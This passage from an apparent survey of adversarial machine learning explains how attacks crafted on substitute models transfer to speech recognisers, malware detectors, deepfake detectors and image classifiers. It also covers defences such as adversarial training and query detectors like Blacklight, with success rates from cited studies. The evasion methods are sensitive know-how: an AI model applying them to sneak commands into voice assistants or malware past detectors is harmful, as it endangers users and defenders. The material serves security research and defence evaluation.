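| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 87 |

These results show that targeted transfer between speech recognisers is possible, even into a commercial system of unknown design, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. For each command, the examples were snapshots of one attack on one clip, so 120 successes out of 141 is closer to one success than to 120 independent ones. An attack counted as successful if the command appeared anywhere among DeepSpeech's ten most probable transcriptions or Microsoft's top five. The 2020 researchers also checked the top ten, but found no successes.

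The changes were also loud. Their signal-to-noise ratios, defined as 10 log₁₀(signal power / noise power), ran from about 4 to 12 decibels (dB), where a lower ratio means a louder change. At 5 dB, the original sound has only about three times the power of the change.

Chen and colleagues found that clip length affected the timing of the command within an example, which may explain why these examples transferred. With four-second clips, the substitute could recognise "weather" from a pattern unlike normal pronunciation, in an extreme case lasting only 120 milliseconds. With one- or two-second clips, the timing was closer to ordinary speech, and two-second clips gave the best results. An example that resembles the spoken command should work on any recogniser trained on speech, but it is then partly a faint recording of the command and relies less on flaws peculiar to the substitute.

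Olivier and colleagues found some support for the overfitting argument. They normally crafted examples with dropout, which switches off random parts of the substitute at each step so that the attack doesn't depend on any one part. Without dropout, the attack worked faster on the substitute but stopped transferring. But even with dropout, targeted attacks transferred only between recognisers that had gone through a particular kind of training.

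### When any error counts

Most later studies measure the word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Insertions can push it above 100%.

*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* reports untargeted and targeted attacks on the same pairs of models. Some are versions of wav2vec 2.0, which first learns from speech without transcripts. For the untargeted attacks, at 25 dB, a higher error rate is better for the attacker. For the targeted attacks, a lower error rate is better, because the table measures error against the attacker's sentence.

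| Substitute | Target | Errors, unaltered speech | Errors, untargeted attack | Difference from attacker's sentence, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder | LSTM recogniser containing that encoder | 5% | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer encoder | LSTM recogniser | 5% | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM encoder | Transformer recogniser | 4% | 34% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours of transcripts | wav2vec 2.0, 100 hours | 6% | 80% | 48% |
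| wav2vec 2.0, 100 hours of transcripts | wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours | 4% | 84% | 61% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours | 4% | 37% | 63% |

In the top row, the substitute and target share a recurrent encoder, the part of the network that processes the sound. Untargeted examples ruined the target's transcriptions, but targeted ones almost completely failed to produce the chosen sentence. Recurrence can't explain that difference, because both results come from the same two models.

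Recurrence may still have some effect. Adversarial examples made on a transformer raised an LSTM's errors by only nine points, compared with 30 in the opposite direction. With one pair tested in each direction, this difference could also reflect which model makes the better substitute. Some of the LSTM's resistance to targeted attacks is unrelated to transfer. A white-box targeted attack on it succeeded on 66% of recordings at an average of 14 dB, compared with 100% at 37 dB for the corresponding transformer.

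### Recognisers that learned from unlabelled speech

wav2vec 2.0 belongs to a family of recognisers that learn in two stages. In self-supervised pretraining, the network hears large amounts of speech without transcripts and learns to predict hidden parts of it from the rest. Fine-tuning then teaches it to transcribe, using recordings with transcripts. Most of these recognisers take the raw sound wave as input and use convolution followed by a transformer, so they have neither MFCCs nor a recurrent layer.

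Olivier, Abdullah and Raj altered 85 recordings to produce unrelated sentences of similar length. They attacked two large pretrained recognisers at once, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and used a third to decide which version of each example to keep. The changes were quiet, at about 30 dB, where the speech has 1,000 times the power of the change. They then tried the same examples on 12 other recognisers and scored each by how closely its output matched the attacker's sentence, word by word:

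| Targets | Score for the attacker's words | Score for disrupting the correct words |
|---|---|---|
| Six recognisers pretrained on the same kind of recordings as the substitutes | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on different or more varied recordings | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

A score of 50% means that roughly half the words matched, so the target would have output the attacker's exact sentence much less often. The scores are therefore higher than the 2020 survey's all-or-nothing count would give. The 6% to 8% may be little more than chance matches on common words. But when a recogniser outputs half the words of an unrelated sentence chosen by the attacker, the attack has partly transferred, whereas the attacks with DeepSpeech failed completely.

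The four targets without this pretraining allow a rough check on recurrence, because one had recurrent layers and another was a transformer trained on the same transcribed speech. The score for the attacker's words was 5.9% on the recurrent network and 6.5% on the transformer. The untargeted scores were 86% and 91%.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Olivier and colleagues compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with different amounts of it, this time scoring matches by character. Examples crafted on pretrained versions, each fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech, scored 25% to 47% on pretrained versions that had started from different weights. Examples crafted on versions without pretraining scored only 2% to 4% on pretrained versions and 19% to 23% on other versions without pretraining.

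The versions without pretraining were also less accurate, but this does not explain the gap. To check, the researchers included a pretrained version fine-tuned on only ten hours of transcripts. Its word error rate was 11.1%, almost the same as the 11.3% of a version trained without pretraining. Examples from one substitute still scored 43% on the pretrained version and 7% on the other.

Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes models learn more of the same features. Low and high frequencies in speech carry much of the same information, so a recogniser that only has to transcribe can rely on a subset of the features, and two recognisers may rely on different subsets. A network that has to predict missing sound needs to learn nearly all of them. An attack aimed at a precise target sentence has to use many features at once, so it transfers only if the two models share a great many.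 The experiments are consistent with this explanation but did not measure the overlap directly.

### Commercial and recent systems

By 2025, researchers were getting substantial untargeted transfer into commercial recognisers, even from a DeepSpeech substitute. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) added a second goal to existing attacks. The altered recording still had to make the substitute output a chosen sentence, but it also had to resemble a real recording of that sentence in the early layers of a pretrained speech model. The researchers found that matching these layers, which respond to basic acoustic patterns, helped transfer more than matching deeper ones.

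They altered 200 recordings and counted an attack as successful if it changed more than half the characters in the transcription:

| Attack on the substitute | Alibaba | iFlytek | Whisper-large-v3 | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 12.5% | 26.0% | 29.5% | 8.8 dB |
| Standard attack, with the added goal | 38.5% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 8.8 dB |
| Quieter attack | 5.0% | 20.5% | 10.5% | 15.0 dB |
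| Quieter attack, with the added goal | 27.5% | 41.0% | 42.0% | 13.1 dB |

The standard attack's success rate at least doubled on every system without increasing average noise. The added goal also steers the recording towards real speech, which fits the pattern Chen and colleagues noticed. But at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.8 dB, the change has about 13% of the speech's power. Interference that loud may cause some errors by itself, and the measure of success did not depend on the chosen sentence.

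Two other studies also found transfer into commercial services. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that attacks built on a Conformer substitute transferred at average rates of 51.58% to OpenAI's Whisper and 48.24% to Microsoft Azure. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes a method for protecting speakers' privacy by making their speech hard to transcribe. It worked well on four commercial services, while three earlier methods each worked well on only some of them.

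Untargeted transfer still depends heavily on the pair of models. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on live speech that alters a three-second stretch using only what the speaker has already said. At 20 dB, examples crafted for wav2vec 2.0 raised its own word error rate from 2% to as much as 36%, and HuBERT's from 2% to as much as 19%. Examples crafted for HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate to at most 12%. Whisper-small's error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%.

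Xie and colleagues point out that, unlike the other two recognisers, Whisper takes a spectrogram as input instead of the raw wave, was trained on 680,000 hours of labelled recordings, and generates its transcript one token at a time, so it can use context to correct a damaged word. They did not test these differences separately. Whisper is a transformer, so none of the differences is LSTM-style recurrence. Transfer may also depend on the attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes examples that transfer in the opposite direction, from Whisper-small to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. That attack alters the features of the speech and then synthesises a new recording from them.

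Transfer is strongest when the target started as a copy of the substitute. Many organisations privately fine-tune a public recogniser for their own language. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) crafted untargeted examples on four public models and sent them to versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, without querying those versions beforehand. At a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, the average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

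Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Between 30 and 1,000 hours, the error rate under attack fell by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%.

The 2020 *SoK* paper had raised this possibility. An earlier attack, CommanderSong, had transferred from the open-source recogniser Kaldi to the commercial service iFlytek but not to DeepSpeech, and *SoK* speculated that iFlytek was using a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model. The DeepSpeech twins in *SoK* had also started from identical weights, but those weights were random, so each twin had to learn its features separately. A fine-tuned recogniser starts with the learned features of a public model, which an attacker can download.

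## What the failure of transfer says about a target's robustness

A low transfer rate is poor evidence of safety. In the 2020 speech study, no attack transferred between identical copies of DeepSpeech, but an attacker who knew a copy's weights could presumably have fooled it easily.

When transferred examples fail to mislead a target, an attack that uses no substitute can help to show whether the target is robust or the substitute was badly chosen. If this attack succeeds, the target is vulnerable. If it also fails, the target may be robust, or both attacks may be weak.

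### Attacks that only query the target

Query-based attacks work from the target's own answers. If the target returns a score f(x), the attacker can estimate the slope for one feature by moving that feature up and down by a small amount h:

slope ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

Estimating the target's gradient one feature at a time takes two queries per feature, or 1,568 for a 784-pixel image. Later methods use fewer queries by changing many features at once in random directions. If the target returns only a label, the attacker has to work near the decision boundary, where small changes to the input change the label.

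The number of queries an attack needs therefore depends heavily on what the target reveals. Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, cite typical query counts for a targeted attack on one image: about 10,000 when the classifier returns every class's probability, 50,000 when it returns only the top result with its score, and 2.7 million when it returns only a label. Examples transferred from a group of public networks need one query but often fail. Juuti et al. combined the two approaches, taking gradients from public networks and using queries to check progress. Against Google's vision service, this reduced the queries needed for one targeted example from an estimated 20,000 to about 500.

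Rosenberg and colleagues made a similar comparison on a recurrent target, the LSTM malware detector they had successfully attacked using a GRU substitute. Their 2018 label-only attack takes events from generated records that resemble those of benign programs and inserts them at random positions.

| | Label-only attack | Attack with a GRU substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the LSTM | 87.96% | 99.99% |
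| Queries per program | 142.9 | 2,258.4 |
| Events added, as a share of the record | 22.22% | 0.017% |

The LSTM was vulnerable even to the label-only attack, which used no gradient. But that attack added about 1,300 times as many events as the substitute-model attack, so the substitute's gradient was a good guide to which changes mattered.

An attacker pays only once for the 2,240 queries that train the substitute, and each program then needs about 18 more. For n programs, the cost of each is

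2,240 / n + 18.4

The average number of queries per program drops below 142.9 at 18 programs and is about 41 at 100. Rosenberg and colleagues consider sharing queries across programs unrealistic because an attacker usually wants to disguise only one. They also note that a cloud service may block anyone who sends too many queries in a short time, in which case the total matters more than the average. The first argument is weaker for a group that releases many different programs, but the service may still block such a group.

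A failed query attack is also weak evidence of robustness. When the LSTM returned its confidence as well as its label, the best search method succeeded 97.53% of the time with 200 queries. A method designed for images succeeded 16.46% of the time with the same information and number of queries, because it relies on tiny adjustments that a list of events doesn't allow.

Likewise, against the detector that also reads text strings, the label-only attack succeeded 23.76% of the time when it altered only events and 90.06% when it altered the strings too. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks and other known black-box attacks are not guaranteed to succeed. Their failure therefore can't prove that no adversarial example exists.

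### Gradient masking

Transfer attacks sometimes succeed where an attacker with full knowledge of the target fails. The usual reason is gradient masking, where the target's gradient is useless to an attacker but small changes to the input can still fool the target.

Suppose a target rounds its input to the nearest 0.1 and labels it by the sign of the result. At x = 0.34 it computes 0.3. A tiny change to x still gives 0.3, so the gradient is zero and a white-box attack that follows it leaves x unchanged. A substitute trained on the target's answers may learn the smooth score x, whose slope is 1. An attacker following that slope lowers x by 0.4 to −0.06, which the target rounds to −0.1 and labels negative. This attack works because rounding barely moved the boundary, even though it removed the gradient that shows which way the boundary lies.

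The saturated neural network in the 2013 PDF experiment had a milder form of this problem by accident, but some defences create it deliberately. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) describes how two groups of researchers defeated one such defence, defensive distillation. One group transferred high-confidence adversarial examples from a different model, and the other trained a substitute on the target's labels.

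The deepfake detectors tested by Mamede and colleagues had the opposite weakness. White-box attacks, which use the target's own gradients, fooled them 99.78% or 99.96% of the time on average, depending on the method. Most transferred examples failed, as the gradients of most other detectors were of little use against the target.

A target can also mask its gradient and resist ordinary transfer while remaining vulnerable. Hashemi and colleagues tested four defences on handwritten digits and small photographs. Their attacker could see the target's raw scores for each class and trained a substitute to reproduce those scores on noisy copies of the images to be altered. The noise often left the label unchanged, but the attacker could still learn from the scores which changes made the correct class's score fall. Attacks on this substitute produced adversarial examples where two earlier black-box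 attacks could not, and Hashemi and colleagues warned that those earlier attacks gave a false sense of security. Their attack also checked its progress against the target, so it was not a pure test of transfer.

### Using more substitutes

If the substitute is at fault, adding more substitutes should help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with up to 64 public image classifiers, crafting each targeted example on all of them at once. For T substitutes, success against a new target followed

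success rate ≈ α log T + C

where α and C depend on the target and the chosen label. Each doubling of T therefore added about the same number of percentage points, though this can't continue once the rate nears 100%. With only a few substitutes, success varied widely with the choice of models, which makes a test with one substitute an unreliable measure of the target.

The earlier example of accidental weights suggests why numbers help. Each complex substitute there had its own accidental weights, and averaging the substitutes' gradients makes these cancel. For a step of length 1, the approximate results are:

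| Complex substitutes averaged | Cosine with the target's gradient | Fall in the target's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| No limit | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The average is as good as one simple substitute. It can't match the white-box figure of 2.24, because averaging other models, however many, doesn't reveal the weights the target happened to learn.

Liu and colleagues saw signs of this cancellation. When they averaged the gradients of many ordinary networks in the usual way, the result shrank towards zero and the attack stalled, so they used a method that favours directions the gradients share. The part of each gradient specific to one network must therefore be large compared with the part common to all of them.

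*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) gives stronger evidence that useful directions are already present in the substitutes. Its attack uses 20 substitutes and adjusts how much each one counts according to the target's answers. Successful targeted attacks took about three queries on average, whereas a standard transfer method without this feedback succeeded about 20% of the time at best. Three answers can't reveal a gradient with thousands of entries, so they can only help the attacker choose among directions that the substitutes supply.

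Diverse substitutes have also worked against speech recognisers. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports 100% success against online services and voice-controlled devices for an attack crafted on a varied set of recognisers, with no queries during crafting. Two earlier zero-query attacks had reached about 30% and 50%, and an earlier attack that reached 100% used about 100,000 queries. These figures may not come from identical tests, but they suggest that when attacks fail to transfer from one recogniser to another, the choice of substitute is more to blame than the target's robustness.

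### Using better-matched substitutes

One well-matched substitute can be more effective than several poorly matched ones. Among the deepfake detectors, using a substitute with the target's exact network design raised the transfer rate by about 22 percentage points under one attack and 13 under the other. Using one with the same pretraining raised it by 9 and 21 points. Mamede and colleagues also found that when every other detector could serve as a substitute, an average of 96.37% of images had at least one version that fooled the target. The share was at least 63.06% for every target. These figures are upper bounds, like the 64.48% for less similar substitutes.

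Wang and colleagues found an even larger effect in purifiers, defences that clean up an image before it reaches the classifier. One of these, DiffPure, uses a generative model to remove perturbations. With each pixel changed by at most 1.6% of its range, an attack crafted without accounting for the purifier succeeded against DiffPure 6.0% of the time, and one crafted through a simple averaging filter succeeded 7.4% of the time. An attack crafted through a different generative purifier succeeded 63.6% of the time. Across eight purifiers, attacks crafted through that same generative purifier succeeded between 58% and 96% of the time.

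All these attacks used the same classifier behind the purifier, so they don't show how well an attacker would do without knowing the classifier, but they isolate the purifier's effect well. Someone who had run only the first two attacks on DiffPure would have thought it was robust.

### Adversarially trained targets

Adversarial training is the best example of a defence whose low transfer rates partly reflect real robustness. *RobustBlack* tests black-box attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained image classifiers, again with changes of at most 1.6% of the pixel range. LGV uses only transfer, Square uses only queries, and TREMBA and BASES combine substitutes with queries. BASES is the search that needed only three queries on ordinary targets.

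| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| Square | 79.04% | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| White-box (AutoAttack) | – | 43.84% | 25.98% |

Square uses no substitute model, so a poor match between substitute and target can't explain why its success fell from 79% to 16%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 really was harder to fool. But it was much less robust than the first three rows suggest, since the white-box attack still succeeded on 44% of images.

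Replacing the ordinary substitutes with adversarially trained ones closed part of that gap. Against Swin-L, BASES's success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, nearly half the white-box rate. The same change lowered the success rate against an ordinary target by 35 percentage points on average. A possible explanation is that the gradients of adversarially trained targets aligned better with those of adversarially trained substitutes, even when the networks had very different designs.

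In Wang and colleagues' tests, matching the target's training mattered far more than matching its network design. Attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 misled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time, about 0.01 of the 32.2% success rate of a white-box attack. Attacks built on adversarially trained networks of three other designs misled it between 6.8% and 7.4% of the time, or 0.21 to 0.23 of the white-box rate.

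A target's white-box ranking doesn't always predict how well it resists transfer attacks. One model in *RobustBlack* combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. It ranked second against white-box attacks, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much older adversarially trained models. This is probably because its ordinary half resembled the attackers' ordinary substitutes.

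The benefit of adversarial training can also depend on the data. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) covers five detectors and three attacks and, according to Mamede and colleagues, found that adversarial training helped less reliably when the datasets differed. More generally, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) warns that accuracy under a single attack misses much of a model's risk, because robustness varies with the type of attack and the size of the change it allows.

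### Raising the cost and detecting queries

A defender can reasonably reply that an attack matters only if it is practical. If transferred examples usually fail, the attacker needs more substitutes, attempts or queries. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* describes extensive querying as often infeasible. A service that sees the queries can also check them for signs of an attack.

A query attack keeps submitting slightly different versions of one image, and *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) detects this repetition. It rounds each image's pixel values, computes a short code (a hash) for every run of neighbouring values, and keeps 50 of the codes as a fingerprint. It flags an image that shares enough of these codes with an earlier one. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values and, with runs of 20, about 3,050 codes. Changing one value affects at most 20 of them, so on average less than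 one of the 50 stored codes changes.

Blacklight detected most of the attacks tested within two to six queries, and when it rejected every flagged query, none succeeded within 100,000 queries. *MalProtect* (2023) reports a similar defence for malware detectors. Query attacks evaded undefended models more than 70% of the time on average and usually evaded earlier query detectors more than 60% of the time, but they evaded MalProtect at most about 18% of the time.

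These defences have to distinguish an attacker from a customer who sends similar inputs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes, for example, that successive stills from a security camera could trigger an alarm. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive limits on how many attacks such a detector can catch for a given rate of false alarms. Attackers can also adjust the size and direction of their changes to keep queries just dissimilar enough to avoid detection, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains. The 2026 paper cites an attack that gets past Blacklight.

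Query detection also does little against an attacker who trains a substitute on their own data, since they may send the target only the finished example. Li and colleagues leave defense against such attacks to adversarial training. A low transfer rate makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but an attacker with 1,000 malicious files and a 2% transfer rate can still expect about 20 to get through.

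Both protections depend on the attacker lacking something, either a good substitute or the freedom to query. Wang and colleagues point out that a private system often uses a published defence, so a public version of that defence may serve as the missing substitute. Its release would then make the private system easier to fool, even though that system had not changed.
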